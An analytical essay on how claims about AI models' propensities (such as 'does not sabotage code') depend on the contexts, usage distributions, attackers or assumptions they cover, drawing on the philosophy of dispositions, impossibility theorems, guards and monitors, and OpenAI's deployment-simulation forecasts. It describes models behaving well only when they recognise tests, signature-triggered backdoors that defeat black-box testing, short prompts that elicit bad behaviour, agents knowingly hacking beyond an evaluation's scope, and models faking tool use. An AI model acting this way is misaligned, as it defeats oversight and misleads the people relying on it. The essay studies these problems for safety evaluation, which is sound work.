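# What Claims About an AI Model's Propensities Quantify Over: Every Context, Realistic Use, Bounded Attackers or Stated Assumptions

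## What a claim about a model's tendencies says, and the four forms it can take

In AI evaluation, a model's propensity is its tendency to behave in a certain way, while its capability is what it is able to do. The model is usually a large language model, a trained network that takes in text and produces more text by random sampling, so the same input can lead to different outputs. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) give the example of a model that can instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon but doesn't. They expect propensities to matter more as models improve, because fewer dangerous acts will then be beyond the models' abilities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) offers a reason to prefer the word "propensity", which is less loaded than "alignment".

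Propensity claims are often used in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. For example, a company that wants a model to write code in its own repositories, with nobody reading every line, will need to include a claim like "this model does not sabotage code". The evidence needed to support that claim depends on what it means, and it can mean at least four things.

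### The sentence has no truth value until someone names the contexts

Linguists call sentences like "Mary smokes" habituals. They generalise over events without specifying how often or when the events happen. *The Language of Generalization* (2016), a study of when people endorse such sentences, compares the view that speakers mean to convey how often Mary has smoked in the past with the view that they mean to convey how often they expect her to smoke in future. The two frequencies can differ, for instance when Mary has just bought her first pack of cigarettes.

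A listener can fill in what a claim about Mary leaves out by thinking of an ordinary human life, but a model has nothing comparable. The same network may answer a student's question about loops, then work unattended for six hours in a bank's codebase, then be tested in an environment where every file is fake. Suppose it writes clean code in all of these but plants a flaw whenever a file header names one particular company. The claim that it sabotages code is neither true nor false until the speaker says which contexts the claim covers.

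Here, a context is everything that conditions the model's behaviour on a given occasion: instructions, conversation, tools, permissions and surroundings. It includes the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and the ability to act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young use an invented example to show how much contexts can differ. In one version, a model is told in a short prompt that the company will retire it tomorrow and asked whether it would secretly copy itself. In the other, the model is asked nothing and receives what an agent's scaffold would feed it: colleagues arranging lunch, a fire-safety policy, a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade and a folder with deployment instructions.

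They argue that a broad claim about propensities has to generalise across both scaffolds and situations, and that a questionnaire alone establishes neither kind of generalisation. They concede that their case against generalising across scaffolds is preliminary and that the question is empirical. But whatever the experiments show, a claim that covers one context need not cover another.

### One notation and four forms

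Write c for a context and p(c) for the chance that the model commits the harmful act in c. (Someone also has to decide what counts as the act. A lazily written test is probably not sabotage. Take that as settled.) *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) works with the same quantity for single queries and calls it the elicitation probability. Write ε for the highest chance that the speaker is prepared to accept. The sentence about sabotage can then take any of these forms:

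1. A universal claim: p(c) ≤ ε for every context c in a stated domain C.
2. An expected-rate claim: the average of p(c) over a deployment distribution D is at most ε. D lists the contexts a model meets in actual use and weights each by how often it occurs, so the average is $\sum_c D(c)\,p(c)$.
3. A bounded worst-case claim: no attacker in a stated threat class A can push the chance of the harmful act above ε. A threat class is a set of attackers defined by their access, knowledge, skill, time and number of attempts. If P(a) is the chance that attacker a gets the act at least once within those limits, the claim is that $\max_{a \in A} P(a) \le \varepsilon$.
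4. A conditional claim: if assumptions S hold, then one of the other three claims is true.

Each form has a blank (C, D, A or S), and most of a claim's content is in what fills it. A claim that a model never does something is very weak if it covers only a hundred tame contexts, even though "never, in any context" sounds stronger than "rarely, in normal use".

### A million contexts, ten of them bad

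Suppose a model could be run in any of a million equally likely contexts. It always commits the harmful act in ten of them and never in the other 999,990.

The universal claim over all million contexts is false for any ε below 1. The average rate is ten in a million, which would count as excellent for many purposes. An attacker who knows about the ten and can choose the context succeeds every time, while an attacker barred from the ten never does. If a filter removes the ten before they reach the model, even a universal claim of zero harm is true, conditional on that filter.

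All five verdicts are about the same model on the same day, so two people who cite different verdicts may not disagree about any facts.

It helps to put a second model beside this one, with a p(c) of 1 in 100,000 in every context. The averages are identical.

| | Ten bad contexts | Evenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance of harm in the worst context | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
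| Share of contexts where harm is more likely than not | 1 in 100,000 | 0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful act in 1,000 random uses | about 1% | about 1% |
| Success of an attacker who knows and picks the worst context, one try | certain | 1 in 100,000 |

Someone who cares only about the total number of incidents in ordinary use has no reason to prefer either model, but someone worried about attackers should much prefer the second.

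Three of these rows correspond closely to measures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Its "behavior frequency" is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. Its "aggregate risk" is the chance that the behaviour appears at least once when the model produces one output for each of n queries. Its "worst-query risk" is the largest elicitation probability among n sampled queries. This last measure covers only the sample, though it is easy to misread as the worst case over the whole domain. For the model with ten bad contexts, a random sample of a thousand queries misses all ten about 99 times in 100, and the largest probability in the sample is then zero.

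### Which claims imply which

Within C, a universal claim is the strongest of the four. If p(c) ≤ ε for every context in C, the average over any distribution D that stays inside C is also at most ε, because an average cannot exceed its largest value. The claim also limits an attacker who can only produce contexts in C, but that limit applies to each attempt. Over k attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once may reach kε, so a per-context limit of 1 in 100,000 allows a chance of up to about 1 in 100 over a thousand attempts. The universal claim implies nothing about contexts outside C.

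Going from the average back to single contexts is much harder. If the average is at most ε, then p(c) in any one context can be as high as ε/D(c), where D(c) is that context's share of use. In the example, D(c) is one in a million and ε is ten in a million, so the bound is 10, which doesn't limit p(c) because a probability can't exceed 1. To rule out certain harm in even one context with that share, a developer would have to show an average below one in a million. The average does limit how common bad contexts are, since the share of use in which p(c) is at least t can't exceed ε/t. With ε at 1 in 100,000, contexts where the probability of harm is at least one half can make up no more than 2 in 100,000 of all use.

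An expected-rate claim may not hold for a part of its distribution, whereas a universal claim over C holds for any part of C, and a claim about a threat class holds for any smaller class within it. Suppose one customer's workload is spread evenly over a hundred contexts, including the ten bad ones. That customer sees harm one time in ten, even though the developer's figure of 1 in 100,000 is still correct.

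A bounded worst-case claim falls between the universal claim and the expected-rate claim in strength, depending on how much choice the attackers have. If the class includes an attacker who can set up any context in C, the bounded claim implies the universal claim over C. If attackers can only submit a single request drawn at random from ordinary use, it reduces to the expected-rate claim. Between these extremes, suppose an attacker can make any given context at most K times as frequent as it is in ordinary use. The attacker's success rate on one try is then at most Kε. If K is 1,000 and ε is 1 in 100,000, the bound is 1 in 100.

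Safety against a class of attackers guarantees safety in ordinary use only if those attackers can reach everything that ordinary use reaches. For example, an attacker barred from the ten contexts has a success rate of zero, but ordinary users still encounter those contexts at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

An unconditional claim implies its conditional version, but the conditional version implies the unconditional one only when the assumptions are true. In plain logic, "if S, then X" is true whenever S is false, so a claim conditional on a filter that nobody has installed is true but useless. In practice, the claim's usefulness depends on how often S fails. If S holds on most occasions, the overall chance of harm is at most ε plus the chance that S fails. Suppose the filter in the example is down 1% of the time, at random. Ordinary users then encounter harm at a rate of one in ten million. An attacker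 who knows the ten contexts, but not when the filter is down, succeeds on one try in a hundred.

### The limit is one number and the confidence is another

"We are 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000" contains two probabilities. The limit of 1 in 100,000 describes the model. The 95% is how strongly the evidence supports that limit, so it can go up with further testing even if the model doesn't change.

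It's easy to run these together, partly because both are small-sounding chances that something goes wrong. Consider a tester who draws a thousand contexts at random from the million and finds no harm. The model with ten bad contexts passes that test about 99% of the time. The clean result is therefore almost no evidence against ten bad contexts, and certainly no evidence for an ε of zero. (How many tests a given limit needs at a given confidence is a matter of its own.)

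Confidence in the limit can also matter more than the limit itself. Suppose the 95% is someone's actual degree of belief that the rate of harm is below ε. The remaining 5% covers every possibility in which the rate is higher, perhaps including a model that does harm nearly every time. In that case, the overall chance of harm on the next occasion could be close to 5%, and tightening ε from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million would barely change it. A safety case with a tiny ε but little information about confidence therefore leaves out the larger part of the risk.

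### What philosophers have made of "tends to"

Philosophers have long disputed nearly the same question about dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass. The obvious analysis, called the simple conditional analysis, is that a thing is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if it were struck. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls this "Simple indeed – but false", and credits the refutation to C. B. Martin. Lewis imagines a sorcerer who would instantly make a fragile glass sturdy if anything struck it. The glass is as fragile as the unprotected ones from the same production line, yet it would not break if struck. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as someone put it to the test.

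People who test AI models have a similar worry about evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested and may change how it behaves. For example, a model might sabotage code in real use but behave well whenever it recognises a test. We can describe this tendency with p(c) without contradiction, because the chance of sabotage is low in test contexts and higher in others. It would be a mistake to infer the chance in other contexts from the chance in tests.

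A different counterexample bears on filters. A fragile glass packed in padding would not break if struck, but most people would still call it fragile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) reports that some defenders of the simple analysis respond that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. Similarly, the model with ten bad contexts and a filter can be described as safe, or as an unsafe model protected by a filter. Either description works as long as the safety case states whether the filter belongs to the system it describes or to the assumptions S. In both cases, the claim no longer applies if someone uses the model without the filter.

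Manley and Wasserman's *On Linking Dispositions and Conditionals* (2008) makes the proposal closest to the four forms. It replaces the single conditional with a proportion: a thing is disposed to do M when C if and only if it would do M in some suitable proportion of C-cases, where a C-case is one specific way for the trigger C to occur. As Vetter explains in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* (2011), their argument uses the example of a sturdy concrete block with an Achilles' heel. The block withstands heavy blows, but if it lands on one particular corner, at just the right angle and with just the right force, a chain reaction breaks it. Nobody would call the block fragile, because one breaking case out of very many is too few.

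The model with ten bad contexts is like that concrete block. If Manley and Wasserman are right about ordinary usage, then "this model does not tend to sabotage code" is true of it. A developer could say so in good faith and still mislead a listener who is planning for attackers. The proportion of cases that counts as suitable also varies. Manley and Wasserman's Fred becomes violent on about a third of evenings, which is enough to make him disposed to violence in the evening. So saying that a model "tends to" do something is like making an expected-rate claim without stating D or ε.

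Vetter accepts the basic insight but objects that the word "suitable" doesn't specify suitable for what. On her rough figures, a fragile thing might break in 70% of the cases where someone drops it but in under 1% of all situations, since glasses spend most of their time in cupboards. A listener learns very little from a quantifier that can mean almost anything between "some" and "all". The encyclopedia's entry adds that there are infinitely many cases, and it is hard to see what would make one way of weighting them correct. For AI models, actual use partly answers this second objection by supplying a weighting, but use changes, and an attacker would weight the cases differently.

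Vetter also describes a plate that has a 99% chance of breaking each time it is dropped. Manley and Wasserman's original wording mishandles this plate because it counts a case only if the object would break in it, and this plate might not. One repair is to count the cases in which the plate would probably break, which takes one threshold for the chance within a case and another for the share of cases. Vetter prefers to define cases so finely that each includes its own chance outcome, which leaves a single overall proportion, and she puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants the more complicated version. She may well be right about plates, but the burden is easy to meet for safety claims. The overall proportion is the same for the model with ten bad contexts and the model whose bad behavior is spread evenly, so explaining why an attacker would care which one he faces requires separating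 the chance within a context from the share of contexts.

There is one serious attempt to free propensities from the mixture of cases altogether. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, complain that a single propensity score depends on which situations the benchmark happens to contain. In the notation above, it is an average over the test designer's D. They borrow instead from psychometrics and treat a propensity as a hidden quantity θ, such as a degree of risk aversion. Each test item has a band, from $b_l$ to $b_u$, within which θ has to fall for the model to do well, and the chance of success on the item is

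$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)),$$

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, a sets how sharply success falls off at the edges, and A scales the peak to 1. A reckless model and a timid one both fail an item about choosing sensible bets. GPT-4.1 annotated the bands from written rubrics, and the researchers then estimated θ from which items a model got right. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks that the researchers had held back.

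This would be a large step if it worked for sabotage, because one estimated number would give the chance of harm in untested contexts. But there are reasons to doubt that it would. The four traits in the study were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and a readiness to make claims about things one doesn't know, all of which plausibly vary smoothly from case to case. The range of θ values also came from prompting the models in one direction or the other, so θ itself changes with the context. And the formula gives the same chance to any two items with the same band and sharpness. A bad context that differs from its neighbours only in a detail the rubric doesn't cover, such as a company's name in a file header, would therefore get the same prediction as they do.

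## Claims that hold in every context

A developer whose model writes code that nobody reads would most like to say that the model won't sabotage code in any context. This is a universal claim, which is much stronger than a claim that the model behaves well on average, but there are reasons to want it.

The developers of a general-purpose model can't list all its uses, and its average behavior across the listed uses sets no limit on its behavior in the others. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that most AI research shows what a system can do, while alignment research in general has to show what nobody can make a system do, even under untested conditions. On that view, a score of 99.9% on a safety benchmark is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. This standard seems appropriate for sabotage but not for minor errors such as spelling mistakes.

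An agent also helps choose its own contexts. When it opens a file, installs a package or messages someone, it changes what it will read next. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. Großmann (2026) recounts in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called this a misalignment incident because the agents recognised that the attack was unintended and continued anyway. One agent wrote that the exploit was outside the intended scope, but the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

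Systems can also change their surroundings more slowly. Großmann cites work on predictive policing in which sending more police to an area led to more recorded crime there, which led the model to allocate still more police. Deployment may therefore replace the distribution of contexts that a pre-deployment average describes.

Some failures also can't be undone, and estimating an average rate by counting failures is no use if the first one is a catastrophe. This is a reason to require a tiny ε more than a reason to cover every context. The model with evenly spread harm satisfies a universal claim at 1 in 100,000, but over a million uses it will almost certainly do harm at least once.

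### The inputs a system could meet and the inputs it will meet

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) states two versions of the claim. Under one, a system is "fully aligned" if it does not engage in misaligned behaviour in response to any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of our universe. This includes very unlikely inputs, such as a scene in which a nuclear bomb, a ten-kilometre asteroid and a bolt of lightning all hit the same bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond, but not a change in the laws of physics.

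The definition is less demanding than it looks in two respects. First, it covers only inputs that arrive through the channels the designers intended, which excludes edits to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). Carlsmith compares this to a soldier's loyalty, which need not withstand brain surgery. Second, it counts unintended behaviour as misaligned only if the behaviour comes from problems with the system's objectives, so a system that somebody deceives into causing a disaster may still be fully aligned.

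A system is "practically aligned" if it does not engage in misaligned behaviour "on any of the inputs it will in fact receive". This is still a universal claim, so a single misaligned act makes it false, even if it comes on the four-hundred-millionth input. "Practically" here does not mean "nearly" or "usually". The claim covers fewer inputs than a claim about every possible input, but nobody knows in advance which ones, because they depend on future users, future events and the system's own actions.

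The model with ten bad contexts in a million will probably encounter none of them in 1,000 random uses, in which case it was practically aligned. The chance of encountering none falls to 37% over 100,000 uses and to about 1 in 22,000 over a million. It falls because a longer deployment puts more contexts into the domain, even though the model is the same.

Carlsmith holds that practical alignment is ultimately what we care about. He still sees a point in full alignment, since it gives safety that does not depend on predicting or controlling inputs, and he calls it a red flag if a system would seize power in some physically possible circumstances. He also narrows the claim by limiting it to power-seeking (PS). For example, a system that manages an electrical grid might cut off one town during certain storms because of a flaw in its objectives. That behavior is misaligned, but the system is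 not trying to gain power, so it could still be what Carlsmith calls fully PS-aligned.

Carlsmith's later series of essays, *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, narrows the domain again. It concentrates on "dangerous inputs", contexts in which the AI has a real option of going rogue and succeeding. The AI needs to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* draws a comparison with image classifiers. Specially altered pictures can fool a classifier in ways that wouldn't fool a person, but the classifier may still be reliable enough for real use.

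Shrinking the domain makes the claim easier to satisfy but no easier to support, because a developer can't test a dangerous input without running the risk in question. All the evidence therefore comes from contexts that the claim doesn't cover. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes" and doesn't think it is hopeless in itself. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance, and engineers got the moon landing right on the first attempt that mattered.

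An AI is harder to test than Bob for several reasons. As systems become more capable, more contexts become dangerous, which leaves fewer for testing. A superintelligence that was good enough at manipulation might be unsafe to talk to at all. There are also contexts that nobody can produce. For example, a developer can't check how a model would react to proof that somebody had factored RSA-2048, because the number is so large that nobody knows how to factor it. The AI might also behave well in tests on purpose, to get to the contexts where it has real options.

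Carlsmith proposes testing on a vast range of safe inputs, learning how behaviour varies with training and circumstances, and building a theory that predicts it. If this works, the tests support the theory, which in turn supports the universal claim. That seems the right structure for the argument, but the theory must be good enough to predict behaviour in the one kind of context where nobody can check the prediction.

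### How a prompt can bring out a rare behaviour

A claim about all prompts can also be refuted by anyone who can write one prompt that violates it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that such a prompt exists for a certain class of models, and their proof shows how to construct it.

They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, and suppose that the model's output is a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

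$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+.$$

One can picture the components as two characters that the model might be playing, with α as the weight of the bad one before anybody has written a prompt. A prompt s then shifts the weights in the way that evidence shifts the odds on a hypothesis:

$$\frac{\text{new weight of } P_-}{\text{new weight of } P_+} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

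The attacker writes s in the voice of the bad character. Each sentence is more likely to come from the bad character than from the good one, by at least β on average on a logarithmic scale, so the odds grow exponentially with the length of the prompt. To bring the model's average score within η of the bad character's worst guaranteed level, it is enough to write

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\eta}+\log 4\right)$$

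sentences. With α at one in a billion, β at 10 and η at 0.1, that comes to about two and a half. If further training made the bad character another billion times rarer, the attacker would need two more sentences.

Common defences lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but don't prevent the attack. If the developer samples n answers and keeps the best, the attacker needs only an extra (log n)/β sentences, which is 0.7 of a sentence for a thousand answers. A fixed opening prompt that tells the model to behave raises the required length in proportion to the length of that opening prompt. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the context and lower the odds of bad behaviour, so the attacker has to write more.

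The theorem has substantial assumptions. The bad component must have some weight to begin with, and it has to stay bad after every possible prompt. The two components also have to remain distinguishable as the text grows, so that later sentences keep supplying evidence about which one is producing the text, though the theorem still holds if this evidence weakens slowly. The paper's abstract says more loosely that prompts can trigger any behaviour that has a finite probability. Read literally, that is false. In the model with evenly spread harm, the probability of harmful behaviour is never zero, but no prompt raises it, because there is no separate bad component for a prompt to bring out.

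This matters because language models normally give every possible next word at least some chance, and training them to behave well mostly makes bad outputs rarer without excluding them. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) treats deployed systems as a combination of training that preserves the "support" (the set of outputs with any chance at all) and filters with limited computing power. Besides a non-zero probability of bad behaviour, Wolf and colleagues' result requires that a little of it in the prompt makes more of it likely.

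This happened in at least one model, Meta's Llama 2 13B chat, which Wolf and colleagues tested on behaviours such as agreeableness. They could not extract the true bad component, so they trained a copy of the model to behave badly and used its sentences as the prompt. About three sentences were enough to make the original model behave badly. They also found that β was about five times as large in the chat model as in the version without safety training. They conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to prompt.

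These behaviours are statements about oneself or about politics, though, and a model can start making them within a sentence. It is much less clear that sabotage in a long coding task comes from a stable character, or what its α and β would be. Where the assumptions do hold, the claim that a model is aligned on every prompt is false, but the model remains aligned in practice as long as nobody sends a prompt that elicits the behaviour.

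### Checking every input

A particular model may have no such prompt, but *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) combines two older lines of work to argue that no general procedure can establish that a model has none.

One obstacle is computation. Deciding whether even a simple neural network satisfies a property on all of its inputs is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every case, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one. For systems that can run any program with unlimited memory, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm gives the right answer for every system, however long it runs. This follows from Rice's theorem of 1953. For example, an agent might carry out a long calculation and sabotage the code only if the calculation ends. Determining whether the agent ever sabotages the code would then require determining whether the calculation ends, and Turing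 proved that no algorithm can do this for every calculation.

Deployed language models have limited context and numerical precision, so, as Agarwal points out, undecidability doesn't strictly apply to them and NP-hardness is the relevant result. One could in principle try every input, but a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces has 10<sup>100</sup> possible prompts of twenty pieces, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

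The other obstacle is limited evidence, because a test that finishes in reasonable time examines only finitely many inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there are two models that give identical answers on all of them, although one is aligned and the other isn't. A checker that relies on those answers must give both models the same verdict, so it either passes the misaligned one or rejects the aligned one. Together, the two obstacles produce a trilemma in which no checker can be sound (it never passes a misaligned model), complete (it never rejects an aligned one) and fast, though any two are possible together.

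The second argument depends almost entirely on its assumption about pairs of models, and Agarwal's own toy example shows that this assumption leaves out what a tester may know about how a model works. The model in the example takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a hidden cut-off θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Models with cut-offs of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same answers everywhere outside the gap between them, so a tester whose queries all miss the gap can't tell them apart. But a tester who knows that the model works by a single cut-off can ask about 0.05. An output of 1 means that θ is below 0.05, so this one observation shows that the model is aligned over its entire infinite domain. An output of 0 means that the model isn't aligned, unless θ is exactly 0.05.

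With a large network, nobody has that kind of knowledge, and a dishonest supplier could exploit this by using a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anybody can check. The supplier could build a model that behaves well unless its prompt contains the supplier's valid signature, in which case it plants a flaw. Goldwasser and colleagues described undetectable backdoors of this kind in 2022. Testers who can only send prompts and read the replies would have to forge the signature to see the flaw. However many clean answers they collected, they couldn't tell the model from an honest copy, so black-box testing alone can't support a universal claim about a model from an untrusted supplier. This doesn't imply that ordinary training produces such backdoors by accident.

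*The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that, under general conditions, impossibility results of this sort still hold when one allows a small error rate. This is plausible for the ε in a universal claim, since one bad context in a vast domain is just as hard to find whether the limit is zero or 1 in 100,000. It can't be true of averages, because a random sample bounds an average however large the domain is.

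### What the impossibility results leave standing

Each of these results about checking shows that for every procedure, there is some model it gets wrong. A developer can still have good evidence about its own model. A safety case only needs one model to pass a sound check, even if the check would reject many equally safe models. Developers can also design systems to be easy to check. For example, engineers have proved an operating-system kernel correct, although no algorithm can do the same for every program.

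Großmann accepts that worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify, but he argues that they are the right standard for a general guarantee, which has to hold in rare and difficult cases as well as typical ones. His argument does not rest only on computational limits. Monitors can miss harm, and he reports a 2026 result by Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient input filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Training uses finite examples and imperfect stand-ins for what people want. Agents that are aligned one at a time may behave badly as a group, so a guarantee would also have to cover the other agents around a model. He regards guarantees relative to a world model as conditional on that model.

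Großmann concludes that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended deployment. His argument is convincing against a certificate that any model could earn for any use, but much weaker against a claim about one agent with six tools in one repository. He allows that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives the clearest account of which restrictions help. A guard is a program that inspects each output of a model and either passes or blocks it. A policy is a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard is exact if it blocks those outputs and passes all others. The paper proves that, if the model can produce any finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always tell whether an output is forbidden. The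 core of the proof is that an exact guard for such a model is itself such an algorithm, because it correctly classifies every string.

A guard can enforce a list of banned phrases exactly, because whether a text contains one is decidable. Whether a program would perform a harmful action when run is undecidable, so any guard that blocks every harmful program also blocks infinitely many harmless ones.

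For agents, monitoring actions can work better than judging text in advance. If the harmful actions are on a definite list, and a monitor sees every action and can stop it, the monitor can enforce the ban exactly. "The agent never deletes the production database" can then be a true universal claim about the agent together with its monitor, whatever the agent's propensities are. The monitor can't guarantee that the agent never writes code with a hidden flaw, or prevent most other sabotage in this way, because the actions involved are ordinary ones, such as writing a file, and the harm is in what the file contains.

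Even there, the theorem is less damaging to safety claims than it sounds, because a universal claim that no forbidden output gets through needs a guard that blocks everything forbidden, not one that also passes everything permitted. A guard that blocks all outputs would suffice, but it would make the model useless. A less extreme guard could pass only code that it can prove harmless. Amer and colleagues show that for any distribution of outputs and any small δ, there is a guard that lets nothing forbidden through and has a chance below δ of blocking a permitted output. The guard passes the permitted members of a large enough finite list and blocks everything else. For an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can build such guards from every list, because building one requires knowing which outputs on the list are permitted.

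They also note that if output length is limited, as it is in practice, an exact guard exists in principle, though it may be hard to find. For rules that define the forbidden thing by its meaning or effect, they advise dropping the word "never" and stating a tolerated error rate for a specified distribution of use and a specified adversary. In effect, they recommend making universal claims only about actions that a monitor can list and stop, which excludes most of what people worry about in a model's text.

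### Looking inside the model

The cut-off example suggests that understanding the mechanism behind a model's behaviour could also support a universal claim. Behavioural tests cover only the contexts that somebody tries, but the same mechanism produces the behaviour in every context. A person who understood it could perhaps see that it never leads to sabotage. Reading the weights might also reveal machinery for checking a secret signature, which prompting never would.

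Carlsmith groups three ways of getting such access as transparency tools. Developers could build agents out of parts whose interactions people can follow, even if the parts remain opaque. They could work out what goes on inside existing networks, which is the aim of interpretability research. Or they could switch to a kind of AI that is easier to understand. He sees possible barriers to this understanding: very capable systems may use concepts that humans can't grasp, and some of what a network computes may have no shorter description than the network itself.

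If researchers find a component that is active whenever a model plans sabotage and remove it, they can conclude that the model won't sabotage code in any context only if no other part of the network could ever do the same job. That premise is itself a universal claim. If its only support is that the component was involved in every case of sabotage they examined, they are still generalizing from tested contexts to untested ones, but now about the model's internals. Amer and colleagues make a similar point about probes, which are simple detectors trained on a network's internal activity. Probes can provide evidence about particular systems, but a claim that a detector covers unanticipated forms of deception needs more support than its past successes.

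Unlike behavioural evidence, internal evidence can support a universal claim, but only if it shows that the mechanism works the same way throughout the domain. A proof from the weights would show this. Weaker internal evidence can still make it less likely that a model that passes every test would behave badly in some other context.

Claims about goals are attractive because a goal seems to apply everywhere. One might expect an AI committed to following instructions to follow them even in contexts nobody has tried. Carlsmith thinks the most important commitments concern actions, such as refusing any option to go rogue. He thinks these tolerate more error than long-term aims that the AI is trusted to pursue without correction. He concedes that an AI with some long-term aims might look for the nearest strategy its refusals don't rule out, and that strange motivations make behaviour in new contexts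 harder to predict. He calls relying on such motivations in systems smarter than humans extremely dangerous, though he is more hopeful than some that it could work.

A claim about a model's goals may not hold across contexts if the goals change. If Wolf and colleagues' picture of a model as a mixture of characters is roughly right, a few sentences can replace one character with another that has different goals. Even a model whose goal is always to follow its instructions can make mistakes, such as misreading an instruction and deleting the wrong database.

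## Claims about the average rate over realistic use

Many failures don't require a claim about every context. If a chatbot sometimes pretends to have searched the web, its developer mostly needs to know how often users will run into this. An expected-rate claim gives that frequency, and the developer can check it by stating a rate before release and comparing it with the rate observed afterward. A random sample of real use can support the claim even if nobody understands how the model works.

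Most safety tests don't measure a model's average failure rate in realistic use, because developers choose prompts that are likely to cause failures. OpenAI builds its Challenging Prompts benchmark from real conversations in which earlier models failed. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that GPT-5.4's average failure rate was 21% on the benchmark's harassment prompts, but that it produced harassment in only about 0.06% of turns in actual use.

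### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, published a way to estimate the second kind of figure before release in June 2026. They call it deployment simulation. For a candidate model X that will follow an older model Y, it has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest. What remains is a prefix.
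2. X writes the next reply to each prefix.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers add anything new to their list of categories and freeze a grader for each one (a prompt with which another model labels replies). The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on X's real traffic and compare.

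They write $r_c(X \to Y)$ for the simulated rate of misbehaviour in category c, and $r_c(X)$ for the realised rate once X is in use. If $p_c(h)$ is the chance that X's reply to prefix h falls into category c, then

$$r_c(X \to Y) = \sum_h D_Y(h)\,p_c(h), \qquad r_c(X) = \sum_h D_X(h)\,p_c(h),$$

where $D_Y$ and $D_X$ are the distributions of prefixes that the two models meet in use. Nobody can sample from $D_X$ before release, so the method borrows the old model's users. It also simulates only one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

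### How good the forecasts were

The study covers about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, deployed between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast rates in 20 categories, from hate speech to lying about tools. They registered forecasts in March before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April. By then GPT-5.4 was in use, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for the earlier models are retrospective.

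According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. In the disallowed-content categories that the Challenging Prompts benchmark also covers, the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one release to the next in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the benchmark did so in 7.

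That comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. Three of the benchmark's six misses were for extremism, where none of the models failed on any prompt, so the benchmark predicted no change. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the benchmark in 7. The 1.5-fold cutoff also depends on what happened after release, so a developer with a new forecast can't tell whether it belongs to the favourable group. Over all 27 cases, simulation was right in 20 and the benchmark in 16.

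A forecast that simply repeated GPT-5.2's rates was harder to beat. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that simulation would do better than this forecast, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). They scored each forecast by how surprising the real counts would be if that forecast were true. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average.

Some individual forecasts were much better or worse than the averages suggest. Lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000 turns, close to the forecast of 198. Fabricated facts rose from 268 to 322, but the forecast predicted a fall to 127. Simulation beat rate estimates derived from Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat that result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

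The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been too low by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues concede that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the current method.

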